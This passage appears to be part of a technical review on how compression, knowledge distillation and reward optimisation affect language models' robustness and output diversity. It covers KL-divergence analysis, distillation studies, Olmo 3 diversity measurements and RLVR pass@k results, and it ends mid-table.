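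Compressed models need to be tested for safety separately from general performance. Across 17 pairings of compression method and model, von Rad and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much of each a model kept. When compressed with GPTQ, LLaMA kept nearly all of its knowledge score, but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) fell from 87.0% to 37.0%. The size of that fall is uncertain because, in a check of 13 jailbreak answers, the automatic judge agreed with a human on only eight.

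## Distillation from a larger model

A pruned or quantised model starts with most of the original's behaviour, whereas a distilled student usually starts from random weights or its own pretraining and learns about the teacher only from the teacher's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. (Minitron, which starts from a pruned copy of its teacher, is an exception.) If those outputs don't reveal how the teacher behaves under new conditions, the student may behave differently from the teacher under those conditions.

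### The distillation loss

The usual training loss has two terms. In the form that Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, use for language models, the loss for an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\big[-\ln p_S(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha \sum_j p_T(j \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_T(j \mid x)}{p_S(j \mid x)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token.

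The first term is the ordinary training loss, which doesn't involve the teacher and is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. The second term is the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, summed over every possible answer $j$. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. When $\alpha$ is zero, the student trains without a teacher.

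The second term gives the student information that the correct answer lacks. A photograph might be labelled only "cow", while the teacher assigns a probability of 90% to cow, 9% to horse and 1% to camel. The student can learn from these numbers that cows look more like horses than like camels.

Many versions also divide both models' logits by a temperature $\tau$ and multiply the second term by $\tau^2$ to keep the size of the training signal roughly constant. At $\tau = 2$, the teacher's probabilities in this example become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the less likely answers have more influence on the student.

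### Why agreement on one dataset isn't enough

The loss is an average over the distillation data, so two students that agree on that data have the same loss even if they differ elsewhere. If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a teacher that recognises the animals and a student that recognises the ground could give the same probabilities for every picture, and the second term would be zero. But the student would classify a camel in a meadow as a cow, while the teacher would classify it correctly.

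In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) call this an identifiability problem. They trained one ResNet-56 to imitate another on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Because the two networks had the same design, the student had the capacity to copy the teacher perfectly. Adding computer-generated images to the distillation data made the two agree more often on test images, but they never came near the 99% agreement that a much smaller network reached on handwritten digits. A key reason, more basic than identifiability, was that training failed to find a close match even on the distillation data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%.

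Disagreement with the teacher isn't necessarily harmful. In the ResNet-56 experiment, the student was at first more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as it agreed with the teacher more. When the teacher was a combination of three networks, and so more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. All these tests used in-distribution images, so they don't show how often student and teacher disagree under distribution shift.

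One remedy is to query the teacher on a wider range of inputs, but its answers to unfamiliar inputs may be poor. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled image classifiers on blends of two photographs, which the teachers had never seen in training. They found that for blends close to half and half, the teachers' outputs reflected confusion about the input more than useful similarities between classes. The students still improved, and with the strongest teacher, their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.3% with blended images and 82.8% without.

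### Copying probabilities or training on the teacher's text

Many developers have the teacher write answers to a set of prompts and then run supervised fine-tuning on the text, without using the teacher's probabilities directly. This is still a form of distillation, because each token in the text is a sample from those probabilities. But one sample carries less information than the full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 40%, a single answer contains only one of them, and the student needs many similar passages to learn the proportions.

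*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separates the choice of whether the teacher or the student writes the text from the choice of how the loss compares their probabilities. Developers often make these two choices together. The formula above uses forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL swaps the two models, so it averages over the student's. Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% to three answers, and two students can't match it exactly.

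| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, 2%, 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the first student for almost never giving an answer that the teacher often gives, so the second scores better. Reverse KL penalises the second student for often giving an answer that the teacher almost never gives, so the first scores better.

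Zucchet and Linderman prove a general version of this result for forward KL. Let $H$ be the average entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly. Once training with forward KL has settled,

$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + \text{remaining KL divergence},$$

with all three terms averaged over the training data. The student is therefore at least as uncertain as its teacher. Reverse KL has no such guarantee and usually lowers entropy. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5% of tokens, while a student trained with reverse KL did so at only 6.8%. In that method the student writes the text, but Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL is what lowers the entropy.

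Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's text minimises a sampled estimate of forward KL, so it shouldn't make the student's word choices less varied than the teacher's on that text. But if the teacher's text has little variety, fine-tuning can make the student's word choices much less varied than its base model's.

### Distilled BERT models

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) presented the best-known early evidence that distillation reduces robustness in language models. They studied BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 109 million parameters, and two distilled versions with 66 million, DistilBERT and MiniLM. They trained each model on three tasks, then tested it on data similar to the training data and on out-of-distribution (OOD) data designed so that shortcuts would fail.

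The first task, MNLI, is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the training data, it often does when the two share many words, so word overlap is a spurious feature. The OOD test, HANS, has pairs with high overlap where the second sentence may not follow. For example, "The judge next to the lawyer smiled" does not imply "The lawyer smiled". The second task, FEVER, is to check claims against evidence, and the third, QQP, is to identify pairs of questions with the same meaning.

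The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each smaller model lost relative to BERT-base. The last two models are the same size as the distilled ones but were not distilled. Each FEVER OOD figure is an average over two test sets.

| Model | MNLI, ID | HANS, OOD | FEVER, ID | FEVER, OOD | QQP, ID | PAWS-wiki, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.9 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
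| MiniLM | 1.1 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 3.4 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Six-layer BERT trained from scratch | 2.6 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

On MNLI and FEVER, the distilled models lost two to eight times as much accuracy out of distribution as in distribution, so the generalisation gap grew. DistilBERT scored 82.3% on in-distribution MNLI data, compared with 84.2% for BERT-base, but only 51.2% on HANS, compared with 59.8%. A developer who tested only on the MNLI data would have missed the larger drop. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, so DistilBERT lost nearly all of BERT-base's modest advantage over chance. On PAWS-wiki, BERT-base itself scored only 48.9%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

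Du and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to shortcuts. They divided the MNLI test questions into easy ones, which a shortcut can answer, and hard ones. As they pruned BERT-base more heavily, accuracy fell faster on the hard questions, widening the gap between the two groups from 16.1 points at 40% sparsity to 22.7 points at 85%. For distilled models, they report only that MiniLM had a gap of 17.7 points, and they give no figure for BERT-base to compare it with.

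The two models made without distillation were almost as fragile, which suggests that small size explains most of the OOD loss. Du and colleagues found that the distilled models had a slightly larger gap relative to BERT-base on average across the three tasks. But all four small models scored between 51% and 52.2% on HANS, which is too close to chance to rank them usefully.

The distilled models had learned from their teacher on general text, then trained on each task without the teacher. Distilling on the task itself reduced the loss of OOD accuracy. When the researchers added BERT-base's probabilities to MiniLM's training on MNLI, its HANS accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.7%. Making the teacher's probabilities less confident on easy examples raised it to 57.8%, with no loss of ID accuracy.

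### Distillation compared with ordinary pretraining

A developer choosing a small model needs to compare models of the same size trained with and without a teacher. Lu and Liu made this comparison using a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained each time on the same 50 billion tokens of educational web pages in the same order. They tried 24 teachers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. They ran the OOD tests on 11 other collections, including news, program code, legal documents and mathematics.

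Distillation usually lowered perplexity more on out-of-distribution (OOD) data than on in-distribution (ID) data. A teacher with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, lowered it by 4.2% ID and by an average of 8.9% OOD. Even a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of data, lowered it by 1.0% ID and 3.5% OOD, but the weakest teachers raised it both ID and OOD.

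Part of the larger OOD gain would come with any improvement to the model. When Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without a teacher on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, ID perplexity fell by about 5% and average OOD perplexity by about 7%. The best distilled students gained somewhat more OOD than expected from this pattern. However, Lu and Liu chose the best value of $\alpha$ separately for the ID and OOD tests, so a single student might not achieve both gains.

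These results are compatible with the losses in the BERT study, because a student can be less robust than its teacher and still more robust than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. The results also concern general pretraining, where the distillation data are broad, while MNLI has a strong shortcut that a student can learn instead of the task.

### Reweighting the teacher's answers

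*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, September 2026) is the most direct recent study of what students inherit. Kannangara and Dutta state that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger OOD than ID, but their results tables list only students, so readers can't check the size of either gap. Du and colleagues found the same pattern on two of three tasks.

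Researchers have proposed two reasons why distillation may make a student model less robust to distribution shift. First, the distillation data contain spurious features, which the student learns. Second, standard distillation weights every example equally, so the student imitates the teacher even on examples where the teacher relies on a spurious feature.

Their method has a remedy for each. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites every training example in several ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, for instance by using different words, changing the style or adding a distracting detail. The student trains on all the versions. The researchers then measure how much the teacher's predictions vary between versions of example $i$. The average disagreement over all pairs of versions is $D_i$, and the example's weight in the second term of the loss is

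$$w_i = e^{-D_i/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how strongly disagreement counts. With $\kappa = 1$, an example with a disagreement of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90, and one with a disagreement of 0.7 gets 0.50. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 in each batch of training examples.

The students were a small DeBERTa model, which labels text, and a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each task had one ID test and two OOD tests. The table averages the published scores over both students and, for OOD, over both tests. "Paraphrases" means standard distillation on all the rewritten examples, weighted equally.

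| Task | ID, standard | ID, paraphrases | ID, weighted | OOD, standard | OOD, paraphrases | OOD, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 82.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Question answering | 73.1 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 46.2 |
| Finding names | 80.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment | 93.1 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 85.1 |

The full method scored 4.34 points higher OOD than standard distillation on natural language inference (MNLI) and 14.94 points higher on question answering. Paraphrases alone gained 2.60 and 14.48 points, so weighting supplied about 40% of the gain on MNLI and 3% on question answering. It mattered more for finding names and for sentiment, where paraphrases alone lowered OOD scores and weighting more than made up the loss. However, the sentiment result required different settings from the other tasks.

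The paraphrases also made the training set about five times as large. All methods used the same number of passes through their data, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

The 14.94-point gain in question answering came with a 23-point fall in the ID score. The generalisation gap shrank from about 42 points to 4, mostly because the student became much worse on familiar questions. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the ID test. Alternatively, the student may have stopped recognising questions that the passage doesn't answer, which the ID test includes. A student that always attempts an answer would lose points on those questions and could gain on tests with fewer of them. The published scores don't separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

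The method also can't detect every spurious feature. If the teacher relied on a cue present in all versions of an example, its predictions would be consistent and the example would get a high weight. Kannangara and Dutta prove that weighting reduces the influence of spurious features on training, but the proof assumes that these features' effects on the teacher's predictions average out to zero across versions, which isn't true of a consistent bias.

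More distillation data helped at least as much as the method did. The weighted DeBERTa student's score on HANS rose from 52.0%, close to chance, with 5,000 original training examples to 68.2% with 50,000.

### Output diversity in Olmo 3

None of these experiments measured how varied a student's answers are. Karouzos and colleagues did so for Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The study covers 13 checkpoints with about 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model, and follows three lines of training:

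- **Think** models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and the same two stages followed.
- **RL-Zero** models had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

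The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
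|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

SFT on the two teachers' traces reduced the base model's diversity by 62%, and the broader SFT left it 38% below the base model's. The teachers' text is a likely cause, because Zucchet and Linderman found that imitation with forward KL lowers diversity only when the text is less diverse than the model's earlier output. Karouzos and colleagues also attribute the fall to the narrow data.

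The comparison between the two SFT stages is confounded, however. The Instruct model started from the Think model after SFT, so its SFT stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Nobody knows how much diversity would have remained if it had started from the base model. The two datasets also differ in format and content as well as in the number of teachers. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning, accuracy fell on many tasks but diversity did not recover, so the difference in format matters little.

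DPO reduced diversity far more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left. Reinforcement learning then raised Think's diversity by 4 points and lowered Instruct's by 5, although both used the same method. The effect of a training stage therefore depends on the model it is applied to.

The loss of diversity was mostly in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's wording became more varied (its adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories became more alike in meaning (their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Diversity fell most on questions about contested values and common misconceptions, by 78–79% in the Think line.

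### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the loss of varied mistakes, using the method described earlier. If $D_a$ is the embedding distance over all 16 answers and $D_c$ the distance over the correct ones alone, the share of the fall due to narrowing is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{before}} - D_c^{\text{after}}}{D_a^{\text{before}} - D_a^{\text{after}}}.$$

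Suppose training lowers diversity among all answers, $D_a$, from 0.30 to 0.10, and diversity among correct answers, $D_c$, from 0.20 to 0.08. $D_a$ fell by 0.20 and $D_c$ by 0.12, so 60% of the fall in $D_a$ is narrowing and the remaining 40% comes from removing wrong answers.

| Task | Share of the fall due to narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
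| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Embedding distance may understate the narrowing on HumanEval. When compared by program structure, the Think model's correct solutions were much more similar to one another than those of the base and RL-Zero models.

A model that produces a narrower range of correct answers can gain less from repeated attempts. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

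The 93% figure for RL-Zero needs the same scrutiny, because these models are also much less accurate than Instruct and Think. They scored 50–61% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On story prompts, RL-Zero kept about all of the base model's diversity, but a judge model preferred its stories to the base model's only half the time. RL-Zero may therefore have kept its diversity partly because training changed it little, and some of that diversity comes from wrong answers.

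Comparing models at equal accuracy reduces this problem. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. So RL-Zero's extra diversity doesn't come only from errors. But this is only one task, and the Think model wasn't trained to answer with its reasoning switched off. The results don't show that reinforcement learning could raise a base model to Think's accuracy while preserving 93% of its diversity.

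They also don't show whether the lost diversity matters under distribution shift. Karouzos and colleagues did not pair any of their 15 tasks with a shifted version. The studies that did test shift measured accuracy or perplexity but did not compare repeated answers to the same prompt. Researchers could test whether the two kinds of loss are connected by training students from one base model on text from either two teachers or many, then measuring output diversity and the ID and OOD losses. Without such an experiment, we can't use the 62% fall in diversity to estimate how much OOD accuracy the Think model lost, if any.

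## How reward optimisation narrows behaviour

Reinforcement learning slightly lowered output diversity in one line of Olmo 3 models and slightly raised it in another. Such results depend on both the outcome the training objective specifies and how training approaches it. A short calculation gives the specified outcome exactly.

### The optimum of the usual objective

Most reward optimisation tries to raise a model's reward while keeping it close to the model it started from, called the reference model. A model that moves too far from the reference can lose its fluency or exploit flaws in the reward. For one prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of answer $y$, $p(y)$ the new model's probability and $R(y)$ the reward. The usual objective is to maximise

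$$J = \sum_y p(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the reverse KL divergence between the new model and the reference, and $\beta$ sets the weight on this divergence.

To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer $b$ to answer $a$. For each unit moved, $J$ changes by

$$\left[R(a)-\beta\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}\right]-\left[R(b)-\beta\ln\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right].$$

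At the optimum, no such move can raise $J$, so the two brackets must be equal for every pair of answers. Each bracket therefore equals the same constant, $C$. Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) = p_0(y)\,e^{(R(y)-C)/\beta} \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. But that probability can be too small for the answer to appear in practice.

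### Equal and unequal rewards

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model has two correct answers to a problem, with probabilities of 9% and 1%. Wrong answers make up the other 90% and earn no reward. If both correct answers earn a reward of 1, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The last column shows what happens if the first answer earns 1.1 instead.

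| | Before training | Equal rewards | First reward 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 9% | 90% | 96% |
| Second correct answer | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 90% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

With equal rewards, the first answer remains nine times as likely as the second. A reward difference of 0.1 makes it about 24 times as likely. In general,

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

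*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that the usual objective itself reduces diversity, so even perfect training with unlimited computation would produce a narrow model.

Their argument is strongest when rewards differ. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e^{100}$, which is more than $10^{43}$. Reward models in RLHF give graded scores, so two equally useful answers could easily differ by that much because of length or phrasing. The optimal policy would then almost always produce the higher-scoring one.

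In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The optimum then keeps the reference model's ratio between correct answers at any value of $\beta$, so weakening the KL term doesn't raise the rarer answer's share relative to the more common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because one answer can still dominate, but the imbalance was there before training. In the example, the effective number of correct answers (the exponential of their entropy) is 1.38 both before training and at the optimum with equal rewards, and it falls to 1.18 only when the rewards differ.

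Training can narrow a model's behaviour further than this optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. If the base model produced a reasonable share of both, the optimum would have kept both.

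### How sampling favours likely answers

Training can reinforce only the answers it samples, and RLVR typically samples eight or 16 per problem. In the example above, eight attempts by the reference model have a 49% chance of including the first correct answer but not the second, and a 4% chance of the reverse. The first answer is therefore reinforced more often, which makes it more likely to be sampled next time. A KL term pulls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities back towards its starting value, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small.

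Many RLVR runs leave out the KL term. The average reward then doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability between equally rewarded answers, so the objective doesn't favour narrow or varied behaviour. Any narrowing among correct answers in those runs must come from the training process.

Narrowing can also spread from one problem to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares how many training problems a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning with how many the unchanged base model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. It also gave fewer different final answers than the base model on problems it had not yet solved. In this setup, a problem with only wrong attempts contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, so the narrowing on these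 problems must have come largely from training on others.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) suggests how reward optimisation could narrow behaviour. In two models of about three billion parameters, the vectors each model uses to predict the next token pointed in similar directions for different texts (average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66). An update that makes a token more likely after one text therefore tends to make it more likely after others. Because the tokens come from the model's own samples, rewarding them strengthens preferences it already has.

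### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ask when further training on a problem stops being useful. The answer depends on how many attempts a user can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the value of a small increase in $p$ is the slope of pass@k:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

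For pass@1 the slope is always 1, so progress on an easy problem counts as much as progress on a hard one. For pass@256 it falls very quickly as $p$ rises:

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@256 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 256 |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 198 |
| 1% | 92.4% | 20 |
| 5% | 99.9998% | 0.0005 |
| 12.5% (one in eight) | almost exactly 100% | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ |

If a model's true chance of solving a problem is one in eight, more training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can still make the model's solutions more alike, and the effect can spread to problems that the model solves only rarely. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

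However, one success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of a problem's true success rate. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success in about 8% of batches of eight, and its pass@256 could still improve. Allowing for this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues estimate an average slope of 0.27 after one success, compared with 8.73 after none. Most of the potential gain is therefore in problems without a success, but some of the others can also improve.

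They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the problems), with eight attempts per problem and no KL term. Problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% of the training weight at the start to 64% by the end. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on similar new problems stayed at about 72%.

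On two harder test sets, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the same 15 epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The later training therefore barely helped a user who makes one attempt, and it lowered the success rate by 4.6 points for a user who can make 256 attempts and check them.

### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

A fall in pass@k could mean that RLVR only makes a model better at problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The starting models for programming and visual reasoning already had instruction training. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when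 both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, again without a KL term, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500, which they treated as out-of-distribution.

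| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@256 fell by 5.2 points ID and by 0.8 points on MATH-500, which was OOD. Chen and colleagues instead found larger losses OOD after training on problems similar to MATH-500. With REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, pass@256 fell by 4.2 points on MATH-500 and by 8.5 and 9.8 points on the two harder, OOD sets. In both studies the loss was smaller on MATH-500, where the base model already solves 96% of problems within 256 attempts. The difference therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the problems more than distribution shift, and neither result establishes that losing diversity does more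 harm OOD.

Yue and colleagues also found that, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. They read the base model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its successes. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it recovered only part of the lost pass@k.

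By contrast, a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, because the teacher's text contained methods that the base model rarely or never used. Distillation can therefore make a model's answers more alike, as it seems to have done in Olmo 3, and still widen the range of problems the model can solve.

Chen and colleagues dispute the inference that Yue and colleagues draw from pass@k. The total number of problems solved could fall even if the model solves some new ones, because it may lose more than it gains. Across three test sets, they identified 265 problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 new attempts.

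Many of those successes could be due to chance. If each of the 265 problems had an unchanged 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a second set of 256 attempts would solve about 60 of them without any training. But only about seven would be solved twice or more, compared with the 27 that Chen and colleagues observed. This is only a rough check, because the true chances vary from problem to problem, but it suggests that some of the gains were real. Three problems had at least five correct attempts. If a problem's chance of success hadn't changed, there would be only a 3% chance of five successes all falling in the later set.

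Most gains did not last. By epoch 20, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had not solved, but failed 152 of the 711 that it had. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss of 114 problems is strong evidence of narrowing. There is also some, though weaker, evidence that RLVR made unsolved problems solvable.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would raise this to about 2%, and any practical test would record a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution. Training on that problem directly would be very unlikely to find the solution, since 20 epochs with eight attempts each give only 160 chances. The improvement would have to come from practice on related problems. Both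 studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their own training runs were short, so they don't settle what longer training can achieve.

### Training on unsolved problems

If overtraining causes the loss, skipping solved problems should prevent it. Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. Restricting updates to problems with more successes led to progressively larger declines.

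When all eight attempts fail, there is no correct answer to reinforce, so these updates only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. The probability they lose goes to other answers, some of which may be correct. The model can also sometimes solve many of these problems. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all eight attempts 66% of the time.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), is less strict. It uses the number of successes to estimate how much pass@16 would rise with further progress on a problem, and weights the problem accordingly. Problems with no successes get 67% of the combined weight, and those with four or more get none. The comparison below is with W-RF, an existing method that, like BBG, gives correct attempts less influence than wrong ones.

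| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256. But it raised pass@256 above the base model's by at most 0.2 points on these sets, less than one problem on MinervaMath, so it prevented a loss but did not extend what the model could solve. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Stopping training early recovered much of the loss without extra compute. All these results come from one model and one run per method.

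### Changing the divergence

Another approach replaces reverse KL in the objective. As in distillation, forward KL penalises a model for dropping common answers, which might seem to protect diversity, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that it need not. With forward KL, the optimum is

$$p(y) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Correct answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, the two correct answers get 82% and 9%, and wrong answers keep the remaining 9%. If the first answer's reward is 0.1 higher, the second falls to 0.9%, compared with 4% under reverse KL. The same value of $\beta$ doesn't represent the same strength in both formulas, so this doesn't make forward KL worse in general, but it does show that forward KL can give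 less variety among good answers.

Experiments with forward KL have also been discouraging. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), forward KL made training steadier but gave lower final rewards. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than was useful. A KL term of either kind may not preserve pass@k. When Yue and colleagues added a KL term with $\beta = 0.001$, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

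Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Choice of Divergence*, they argue that choosing a suitable divergence from a wider family can limit the fall in pass@k. *SAGE* (2026) keeps reverse KL but changes the reference distribution, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on difficult mathematics problems.

### Rewarding diverse good answers

The ratio formula also shows how to change the reward to make the optimum more varied. Two answers end up equally likely if the rarer one earns an extra reward of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. In the worked example, the extra reward is $0.1 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.22, so rewards of 1 and 1.22 give each correct answer a probability of 50%.

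GX-Chen and colleagues built this correction into a method called MARA. Among the attempts at a prompt, it finds those that score above a threshold and picks the one the reference model considered most likely, $z$. Each good answer $y$ then earns

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left[\ln p_0(z) - \ln p_0(y)\right].$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward, so being unusual doesn't raise a bad answer's reward. When the researchers repeated the task of outputting 1 or 2 with MARA, in many runs the model produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

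A more direct method measures how different the answers are and rewards the difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DARLING. A classifier judges which answers to a prompt mean the same thing, and DARLING multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three and gets two thirds of its quality reward, while the other two jokes get all of theirs.

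The table compares DARLING with GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. It shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which tests output diversity, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges quality.

| Llama model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
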